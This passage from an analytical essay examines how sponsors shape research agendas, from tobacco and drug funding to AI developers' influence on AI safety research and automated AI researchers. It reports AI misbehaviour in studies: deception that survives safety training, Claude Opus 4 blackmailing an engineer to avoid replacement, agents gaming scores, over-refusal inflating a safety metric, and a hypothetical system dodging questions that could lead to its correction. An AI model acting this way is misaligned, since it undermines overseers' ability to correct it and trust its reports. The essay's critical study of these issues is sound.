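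Prescribing changed less than the results would suggest. New prescriptions for doxazosin and similar drugs fell by roughly a quarter between 1999 and 2002, and diuretic prescriptions rose modestly after the main results came out. Doctors also kept prescribing mostly newer drugs after CATIE, the antipsychotic trial, although an old one had done about as well as most of them. CATIE followed nearly 1,500 patients for up to 18 months, much longer than most company trials, and about three-quarters stopped taking their assigned drug before the end. Both trials filled a gap in the evidence, but no company had a sales force promoting the cheap old drugs.

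Public trials also need public money. Graham and colleagues cite an analysis of US universities that found that federal research funding fell and industry funding rose in the 15 years before 2021. They suggest that other countries copy Italy, which taxes drug companies to pay for research in the public interest. A 2003 law requires companies there to pay 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors into a fund run by the national drug regulator. The regulator uses part of the fund to pay for independent studies on rare diseases, how treatments compare and how to use existing drugs better.

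One of these studies, ShortHER, tested whether women with a type of breast cancer could take trastuzumab, a drug that can damage the heart, for nine weeks instead of the usual year. A company that sells trastuzumab would have little reason to ask this question. In the trial of 1,254 women, 88% of those on the long course and 85% of those on the short one were alive and free of cancer after five years. The researchers could not rule out that the short course was worse by more than their preset margin, so the year-long course remained standard, although heart problems were about a third as common on the short one. The result mostly suited the manufacturer, but it gave doctors evidence about a choice they make with every such patient.

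A single trial doesn't show that the levy changed the Italian research agenda. To test that, we would compare how the mix of drug trials changed in Italy after the levy with how it changed over the same period in a similar country without one. Graham and colleagues present the levy as a possible solution, not a proven one.

### Refusing tobacco money

Some journals and universities instead refuse tobacco-funded research or tobacco money. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering research funded by tobacco companies in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals did so in 2013. Harvard's school of public health stopped accepting tobacco money in 2002. The University of California considered a ban but decided in 2007 to require extra review of tobacco-funded proposals.

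Supporters of bans argue that the industry funded research to gain respectability, and that journals and universities should not provide it. Opponents respond that journals should judge the work, not its funder, and that banning research funded by one legal industry could lead to bans on others. Judging by the council's grantees, a ban would have excluded a lot of good biology.

Bans on sponsored research do little to increase the number of studies of the main cause. Without the sponsor's 40 studies of the invented disease, the main cause's share of the research rises from 11% to 100%, but there are still only five studies of it. The 40 teams might find other funding and switch to the main cause, but Myers's results suggest that most would stay with their subject. A ban by some journals can also just move papers elsewhere, as when Juul paid for a whole issue of another journal in 2021.

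The best argument for a ban is that when a university refuses a sponsored chair, fewer students will learn to treat the sponsor's question as the natural one to ask. I expect this effect to be slow and hard to measure.

Graham and colleagues' review does not help settle how general the pattern is, because their search excluded papers that mentioned tobacco or food in the title or abstract.

### Two kinds of firewall

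A firewall is a rule that keeps a sponsor out of certain decisions about how its money is spent. The usual kind keeps the sponsor from choosing which grants to fund, as when outside scientists ranked the applications to the tobacco council. A stronger kind also keeps the sponsor from deciding what range of questions the money can go to.

In the example of the invented disease, suppose the sponsor lets an honest panel award its 40 grants but limits the remit to the four minor causes. The panel picks the 40 best proposals, and none is about the main cause. Now suppose the same panel, judging just as honestly, can fund work on the whole disease. If 30% of the applications concern the main cause and the panel funds them at the same rate as the rest, 12 of the 40 grants go to the main cause. Including the five studies that other funders support, the main cause then gets 17 of 45 studies (38%)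 instead of five (11%).

The Health Effects Institute in Boston comes closer to the stronger kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have jointly funded it since 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution. The sponsors comment on its plans, but an independent board runs it and outside scientists choose the studies. It is best known for settling a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities Study, which reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six US cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups challenged the study after the EPA relied on it to propose limits on fine particles. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team reported almost the same figure.

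Both sides could accept this partly because both had paid for it. Joint funding also makes it harder for one sponsor to keep an awkward question off the agenda, since the other may want the answer. It helps less with questions that neither sponsor wants to ask, and the institute's remit still excludes some questions. For example, a city choosing between a new road and a railway would need to know much more than how exhaust affects the lungs.

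| Funder | Who pays | Who sets the remit | Who picks the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council, main grant programme | Cigarette companies | The companies | Outside scientists |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | Both sponsors at the start, then an independent board within that remit | Outside scientists |
| Italian levy | Drug companies, by law | The law and the drug regulator | The regulator, with outside reviewers |

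Protecting the remit is not enough if the sponsor can stop paying when it dislikes the answers. The makers of heart-rhythm drugs cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of danger, and no rule about choosing grants would have prevented that. A levy avoids the problem for as long as the law lasts, as would a sponsor paying the whole sum in advance. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that any dominant funder influences which projects scientists think worth starting, so public money needs similar protection. A company that gives voluntarily has little reason to give up control of both the remit and the payments, which may be why the two stronger examples in the table depend on a government.

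## Do AI developers shape the agenda of AI safety research in the same way?

The Health Effects Institute can keep vehicle makers from choosing its studies partly because outside scientists do the research. But many leading researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, work for the companies that build the systems. These companies choose what their own staff study, as drug companies do. It is harder to tell whether they have also changed what other researchers study or what governments conclude.

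The answer depends partly on what counts as safety. Some researchers use the term only for catastrophes and misuse involving very capable systems. Others also use it for biased hiring software and for people becoming dependent on chatbots.

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the conduct of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with the tobacco industry's record. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

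Their main evidence is a count of computer scientists who have taken the companies' money. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants, awards, student funding and jobs. They classed anyone with at least one paper since 2015 on the ethics or social effects of AI as an ethics researcher. The percentages leave out people whose records had too little information to judge.

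| Researchers | Direct company funding | Any financial tie, including past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Ethics of AI | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from the 58% that technology companies can influence what most AI ethics researchers work on. But AI researchers in general were just as likely to have company funding, so the count is not evidence that companies singled out their potential critics. The gap in the last column is about three people, and it is hard to check because the university figures behind the 75 add up to only 61. Because 16 of the 49 ethics researchers had no usable record, the true share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%.

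Abdalla and Abdalla count a small award early in a career the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Myers's work on what it costs to move scientists to a new topic suggests that the small award would have had very little effect on what the recipient studied. Abdalla and Abdalla did not examine whether funded researchers chose different questions from unfunded ones, which we would need to know to tell whether the funding shaped the research agenda.

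In "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla write that they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia, because no lawsuit has exposed the companies' documents as happened with tobacco. They also accept that technology has probably done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to identify than a death from lung cancer. They chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after early readers insisted that peer review was enough protection. That reaction may get readers' attention, but it is also a reason to judge the AI evidence separately.

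One of their examples does resemble agenda-shaping. Google researchers organised a workshop on federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's devices. According to a critic they cite, the workshop dealt more with keeping data confidential than with privacy as a human right. A field could publish many sound papers on confidentiality without anyone asking whether a company should use the data at all.

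In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the tobacco comparison differently, to warn against calls to delay AI regulation until there is more evidence. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar calls to cause delay. They ask readers to match three unlabelled quotations to their sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 article on climate and a 2024 letter about a Californian AI bill. They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, partly because companies produce so much of it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. Their figures on faculty funding come from Abdalla and Abdalla and so aren't independent evidence.

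The quotations sound alike, but the situations differ. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the call for more evidence was a poor excuse. Scientists have not reached similar conclusions about many of the risks people attribute to AI. Casper and colleagues don't need the two cases to match, because they mainly propose that governments first make companies supply the missing evidence. They acknowledge that those calling for evidence-based policy are a varied group, but point out that five of the 17 people who wrote one prominent article had company ties that it did not list.

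### What the companies' researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on technical ways to avoid large-scale accidents and misuse, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one of the papers (39%) were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 (24%) were about interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model. None was mainly about control, the attempt to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

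Delaney and colleagues then asked how much each topic would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. Human feedback does well because it makes chatbots both safer and more helpful. "Model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem, do badly. Convincing evidence of deceptive models could encourage regulation, and a company that knows how its product might be unsafe may be easier to sue. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect this topic, along with the risks from AI systems interacting and radically different designs that might be safer from the start. But they noted that Anthropic's own researchers had pioneered the work on model organisms, so incentives don't fully predict what companies study.

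The count covers only published papers, and it reports zero in some areas where companies had published work. For example, the search missed relevant Google DeepMind work on interacting systems because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the search terms.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six US universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

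They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" these. The search matched 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The results for individual topics are more mixed. The percentages below are shares of all generative AI papers, and each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

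| Topic | Universities (3,578 papers) | Companies (1,527 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Invented or wrong answers | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to misinformation than universities did. At the universities' rate, they would have published about 23 papers on it instead of 8. They devoted twice as large a share as universities to wrong answers, which put off customers. We would expect this pattern if commercial interest influenced the choice of topics, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The shares for persuasion and flattery were about the same.

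Universities don't sell chatbots, but they also devoted few papers to these risks, so company incentives can't directly explain most of the neglect. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability overall, compared with 12% for universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the belief that the greatest danger comes from models becoming autonomous, and people can believe that without any commercial motive.

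### Thin topics across the field

The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers everyone who publishes at the main conferences. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of that year's papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The next table compares all 2,182 safety papers from those six years with the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, though the categories match only roughly.

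| Topic | Three companies, 2022–24 | Ten conferences, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and supervising models with feedback | 31 (39%) | 511 (23%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
| Attacks on models and resistance to them | 10 (13%) | 549 (25%) |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 0 | 19 (0.9%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |

The three largest topics make up 75% of the company papers and 83% of the conference papers. Scheming (a model pretending to share its developers' goals), dangerous capabilities, control and biological risks together account for 28 conference papers, or 1.3%. Developers' safety policies treat several of these as the most serious dangers, so the conference papers don't simply follow the companies' stated priorities.

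Silva and Oduro mainly criticize other gaps. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, eight papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly due to the definitions, since most studies of social bias in language models went into a separate ethics category, as they acknowledge. But the 11% figure does not depend on papers about race, and it barely changed as the field grew.

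The labels are also uncertain. Silva and Oduro checked them with a second language model. When the two models disagreed, a human reviewer supported the original label in 96 of 131 cases. A count of conference papers misses much of what companies publish on their own websites, and researchers may have good reason not to publish detailed work on biological weapons. Silva and Oduro did not separate the papers by funder, so the count can't show whether companies caused the gaps.

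There is little research on risks to users' minds, even with a broad definition of safety. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences for work on these risks. They found that ten of the roughly 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with harm to thinking or mental health. They found two on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. Seven developers also said little about these harms in the technical documents they published with their models.

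Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes: commercial incentives, academics following the companies' lead, legal requirements, the difficulty of observing slow harms, and scientists' preference for problems on which they can make quick progress. They say that the list is based largely on their own perception. Toxic sentences are easy to label, but finding out whether students write worse after three years with a chatbot takes at least three years, so researchers who need to publish soon have a reason to study toxic sentences instead.

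### How developers could influence outside research

The most familiar way for AI developers to shape the agenda is through grants. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on the safety of superhuman AI, and named interpretability and the supervision of very capable models among the topics. A year later Anthropic announced a fellowship programme in which its own staff supervise the fellows. A company that lists the topics sets the scope of the research it funds, even if it chooses fairly among the applicants. But company money can also fill gaps, since Anthropic's list included control and model organisms, two of the least-studied topics in the table.

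Companies can also influence a field when the work they fund gets more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. In Strauss and colleagues' data, companies wrote about 30% of the generative AI papers and received 60% of the citations. A student who starts with the most cited papers will therefore mostly learn about the questions that companies study. Those papers may deserve the attention, because companies can afford experiments that others can't.

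AI developers may shape safety research more by controlling access to their systems and data than by funding studies. They can see how millions of people use their systems, while outside researchers mostly work with public versions and small collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies often require academic partners to get approval before publishing. This gives developers some control over which questions outsiders can answer, even without funding them.

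Social media offers a closer parallel to the tobacco council's interest in asbestos. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. This research can be sound and useful and still draw attention away from how the platforms are designed. A study of labels doesn't test whether a platform's ranking system spreads false posts. Showing that the funding displaced that question would require evidence about what the researchers would otherwise have studied.

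Developers also pay for tests of AI models. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. In January 2025 Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and conceded that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

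The secrecy around FrontierMath's funding resembles the sugar industry's undisclosed payment for the Harvard review. FrontierMath is weaker evidence that developers shape the agenda of safety research, because it measures mathematical ability, which few people would call a distraction. But it shows that a developer can commission a measure that other companies then compete on. Researchers who want a measure of long-term dependence on chatbots have no equally wealthy funder with a reason to commission one.

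Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access to models before release, and the developer decides how much time and information to give them. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. This doesn't mean that OpenAI changed the findings, and because METR disclosed the requirement, readers could at least take it into account.

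Developers' safety policies also affect what evaluators look for, because a policy that sets a limit creates demand for a test of that limit. Most of these policies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Silva and Oduro. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use.

### The developers' replies

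The developers' best reply is that they publish findings that make their products look bad. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. Anthropic researchers have also found that training on human preferences can reward flattery over accuracy. In 2025 the company reported that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible for replacing it in an invented scenario where it was about to be replaced.

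The tobacco council's grantees also published unfavourable results, so publishing them doesn't settle the matter. But the cigarette companies publicly denied that smoking had been shown to cause disease, while leading AI developers say openly that their technology could be catastrophically dangerous, so it would be odd to accuse them of using research to hide that risk. Critics could still accuse them of talking more readily about distant catastrophes than about harms they could be sued for now.

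Disclosure is also uneven. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, as Casper and colleagues point out. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew it and published an account, admitting that it had not been testing specifically for flattery before release. Researchers, including Anthropic's, had been writing about the problem for years.

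Counts of papers can also miss some of this unfavourable material. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers report test results for a new model. They also found no company paper on addiction or relationships with chatbots. But in March 2025, the last month they covered, OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab published a trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence.

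OpenAI published that trial alongside an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which nobody else could have done. This supports the argument that some safety research has to happen inside the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to the companies' systems, but they want laws forcing companies to grant it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers samples of usage data, with legal protection for both sides. If outsiders had such access, we could find out whether they would choose different questions than the companies do.

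Companies may also do little research on a topic for innocent reasons. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can study interpretability on small models, so it suits universities that can't afford large ones. They doubt that companies will do much work on designs that are safe from the start, because the work is speculative and no well-researched alternative to current methods exists. The British government has put £59 million into one such approach, taking up a topic that companies had left. In principle, governments could also fund research on deskilling.

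### Intent, agenda and policy

The most direct evidence that companies intend to shape research concerns their own staff. In 2020 Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. These instructions were an attempt to influence how in-house research was presented, and probably which research was done. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that grants to universities may go through similar checks, but they have no documents showing this.

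AI developers study a different mix of safety topics than universities do, but nobody has shown that they changed what other researchers study. Comparing topics may not reveal such influence. In drug research, differences between sponsors are a sign of influence, but critics of AI companies argue that academics copy the companies, which would make the two groups more alike. The overlap between the company papers and the conference papers is consistent with copying, but equally consistent with both groups choosing tractable problems.

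A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and track what each group studied over the next five years. If only the winners moved towards the company's topics, the grants changed what they studied. If neither group changed topics, the company mainly selected people who already agreed with it. The companies could make this study possible by sharing their lists of applicants.

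The effect on policy is the least certain. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The veto doesn't show that companies had influenced research, because they could lobby against the bill without doing so. But a regulator who waits for evidence on a deployed system will often need data that only the developer holds.

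## What changes if an AI system chooses the questions?

So far, people have chosen the research questions, whether at cigarette companies, drug companies or AI developers. AI systems now do a large part of the research work at the leading AI companies, so they could start choosing questions too, though at present they mostly choose how to answer the ones people set.

### Who sets the questions now

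In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps) now put in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This measure may understate the agents' influence, because choosing a question takes far fewer words than writing the code to answer it. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

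Later that month Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. So Claude can lead a piece of research without having chosen it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason to treat the 26% figure with caution. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals.

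The most detailed public example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving or flattering users. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

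The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

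| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which ten failures to study | Chen and colleagues |
| Which tests measure each failure | Chen and colleagues |
| Which model to train | Chen and colleagues |
| Which training method and data to try | The agents, within set rules |
| Whether a method's code could run | Another copy of Claude, applying the researchers' rules |

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that scientists had widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show. Each failure also needed tests that took no more than about 30 minutes to run. For each one, they picked a model that scored between 5% and 90% on every test, so that the agents had room to improve it. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they favour failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, which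 would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. Humans had therefore set the research agenda before the agents started, and it already leaned towards questions that were easy to check.

### How an agenda can narrow without intent

Suppose 20 questions matter for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. For 15 of them, such as whether a training method lowers a model's score on a test of deception, each research run has a 20% chance of producing a verified result. For the other five, such as how the system would behave after months of unsupervised work, the chance is 1% because the answers are slow or difficult to check. An automated researcher has 1,000 runs and gets credit for each verified result.

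| Runs on the 15 questions | Runs on the 5 questions | Results on the 15 | Results on the 5 | Total results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 750 | 250 | 150 | 2.5 | 152.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 105 |

The system gets the most credit by using every run on the 15 questions. It delivers about 200 correct results, and an auditor who repeated all the work would confirm them. But the auditor would learn nothing about the other five questions, which might include the one that matters most for the release. The system would do as well working on those five only if each result on them earned 20 times as much credit as a result on the 15.

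The system can abandon the hard questions without knowing in advance which ones they are. If it tries every question ten times and drops any that have produced nothing, each of the five hard questions has a 90% chance of being dropped, and about 60% of the time the system will drop all five. Each of the easier ones has only an 11% chance of being dropped. Trying everything once or twice and then concentrating on what works is usually good practice, so a narrow agenda can look like good management.

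Human scientists face the same temptation because their careers depend on publications. But some spend years on an unrewarding question because they find it interesting or think it important. An AI system that responds only to credit for results has no such reason to continue.

A second cause of narrowing is that developers can run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose that five reviewers look for missing questions, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular gap. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook it about 0.2% of the time. If they are copies that make exactly the same mistakes, all five will overlook it 30% of the time. The rate for real copies will fall somewhere in between, because they can have different instructions and their output is partly random.

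*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on this problem from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is mainly concerned with copies that share an assumption. In its example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems work. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails. People who treated the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident, even if they could find no mistake in any one of them.

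The third cause is volume. In the first section's example of an invented disease, a reader who picked ten of the 45 papers at random had a 73% chance of finding at least one of the five on the main cause. If automated researchers increased the other 40 papers to 4,000 and nobody added any on the main cause, the chance would fall to about 1%. A reader could still find the five papers with a search engine, but only if they already knew to search for the main cause.

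Bowkis and colleagues say that people are bad at supervising tasks such as steering a body of research and judging whether it is broad enough. They expect automation to leave people in a position like that of a funding body evaluating the results of its grants. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones people tend to miss. If that applies to choosing questions, an automated researcher would learn to produce research programmes that seem complete to reviewers, and the questions it left out would often be ones the reviewers had not thought of either.

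Scientists often discover such gaps later, when something unexpected happens. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is a poor safeguard in AI safety, because a developer could release a dangerous system based on an incomplete assessment before anyone found the gap.

### Avoiding a question on purpose

A system might also avoid certain questions because the answers would work against one of its own aims, such as keeping its developers from changing it. Like the systems in the example, it could do good work on everything else, and reviewers would find no false results. Nobody could tell from the published results alone whether it had such an aim or was only choosing the questions that earned it credit.

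Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside and assume that the system is not sabotaging the work. The study by Chen and colleagues offers little evidence on it, because the researchers chose the subject and the agents could not have avoided it. The researchers' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating, but these were attempts to score better on the assigned subject. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it had copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a banned plan.

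### Evidence that AI narrows research

The largest study of narrowing in research concerns scientists who use AI as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model trained to identify those that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

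Hao and colleagues compared the range of subjects by placing the papers in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measuring how much of the space each group covered. AI-assisted research covered 4.6% less of the space, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, so it speeds up established fields more than it opens new ones.

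This is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison can't prove it. Scientists who adopt AI may already differ from those who don't, and may work on the subjects with the most data. The 4.6% difference is also small, and three times as many papers could cover more ground in total even if they were more tightly clustered. Most importantly here, people chose these topics, and much of the AI was older machine-learning software that could not have suggested a question. The study is evidence that a tool can change which questions scientists find attractive.

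Experiments with language models come closer to testing how an AI system would choose research questions. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals from a language model with proposals from experts in language technology. Other experts, who did not know which proposals came from the model, rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. But when the model generated 4,000 short ideas on a topic, only about 200 (5%) were not near-duplicates.

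Each expert saw only a few of the model's ideas, so the experts could be right that those ideas were novel. Si and colleagues did not ask 4,000 people for ideas on the same topic, and people would also repeat each other a lot, so we can't say whether the 5% is worse than what people would do. The model they used is more than two years old.

Anthropic saw the same tendency in an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model it closes. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and the copies closed 97% in five more days. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the copies "quickly settled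 on similar ideas" and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Optimising one measure can produce a result that is correct for that measure but of little use elsewhere.

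To measure diversity more closely, Chen and colleagues sorted every method the agents had proposed for each failure into seven to ten families, based on the published literature. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On a scale where 1 means the agents used all families equally, diversity stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly during a run.

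The agents' scores kept rising anyway. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. The agents were not stuck on one family of methods either, because on two failures they switched to another when it began to work better. If one method really is best, 98% agreement on it would be a success. It is unclear whether the agents favoured the method because it was best or because the literature they had read was full of it.

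People can also make the agents less conventional. In two extra runs, the agents could try only methods that another AI model judged sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, where human ideas had scored 36, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, where human ideas had scored 41. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the tests the agents were optimising. In a separate audit that simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

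These numbers describe the diversity of methods or proposals within a given subject. None of the experiments let a system divide its effort between easy and hard questions, as in the 15-and-5 example, so they are only indirect evidence of what it would neglect.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues better illustrates what happens when a measure leaves something out. Twelve agents spent a week making a larger model safer on ten dimensions at once. The highest-scoring method closed much more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, but partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this, and their check for it rejected the method. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed this one. If nobody had thought to check whether the model was still helpful, the agents would have produced a model with an excellent safety score that many people would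 have found useless.

### Comparison with tobacco, sugar and drugs

| | Tobacco | Sugar | Drugs | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely reason for neglecting a question | The answer would hurt cigarette sales | The answer might hurt sugar sales | The company would gain nothing from the trial | The answer is hard to check, or the system avoids it on purpose |
| How the agenda changes | Grants and contracts | Grants, contracts and advice to government | The company designs its own trials | Credit, training and instructions |
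| Who fills the gap | Government and university scientists | The dental institute, some years late | Public trials such as ALLHAT | Governments and universities, perhaps using the same models |
| Evidence of the reason | Documents released in lawsuits | Letters in archives | Patterns across many trials | Logs that the developer holds |

The biggest difference is why questions get neglected. A cigarette company had a fixed interest in what people believed about smoking, so critics could predict which questions it would avoid. An automated researcher that chooses questions to earn credit has no interest in any particular answer, and the questions it neglects depend on which results people can verify that year. This is less sinister but harder for outsiders to predict. An automated researcher may also inherit its developer's interests if the developer decides what earns credit. A company that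 rewards improvements on its own safety tests will get research on whatever those tests measure.

Automated researchers are also much cheaper to redirect than human scientists. Myers found that moving scientists far from their subject is expensive, but a developer can give thousands of agents a new subject with one instruction. This makes it easier for a company to steer research away from a subject or toward a gap.

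Agenda-shaping failed to stop the science mainly because research on smoking had independent funders. The tobacco council could spend its money on basic biology, but it couldn't stop other scientists from comparing smokers with non-smokers. AI safety research also has independent funders, and Bowkis and colleagues work for one. But anyone could survey smokers without a cigarette company's permission, while the most capable AI systems are often available only inside the company that built them.

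Outside funders might also use the same few models to plan their research. A government agency and a company with separate budgets could then receive similar lists of questions with similar gaps. This would be a new problem, because the tobacco council and the National Institutes of Health used different reviewers even when they funded the same researchers. The risk may be modest if the agency writes its own list or uses models from several developers. None of the experiments above measured how much the gaps in different companies' models overlap.

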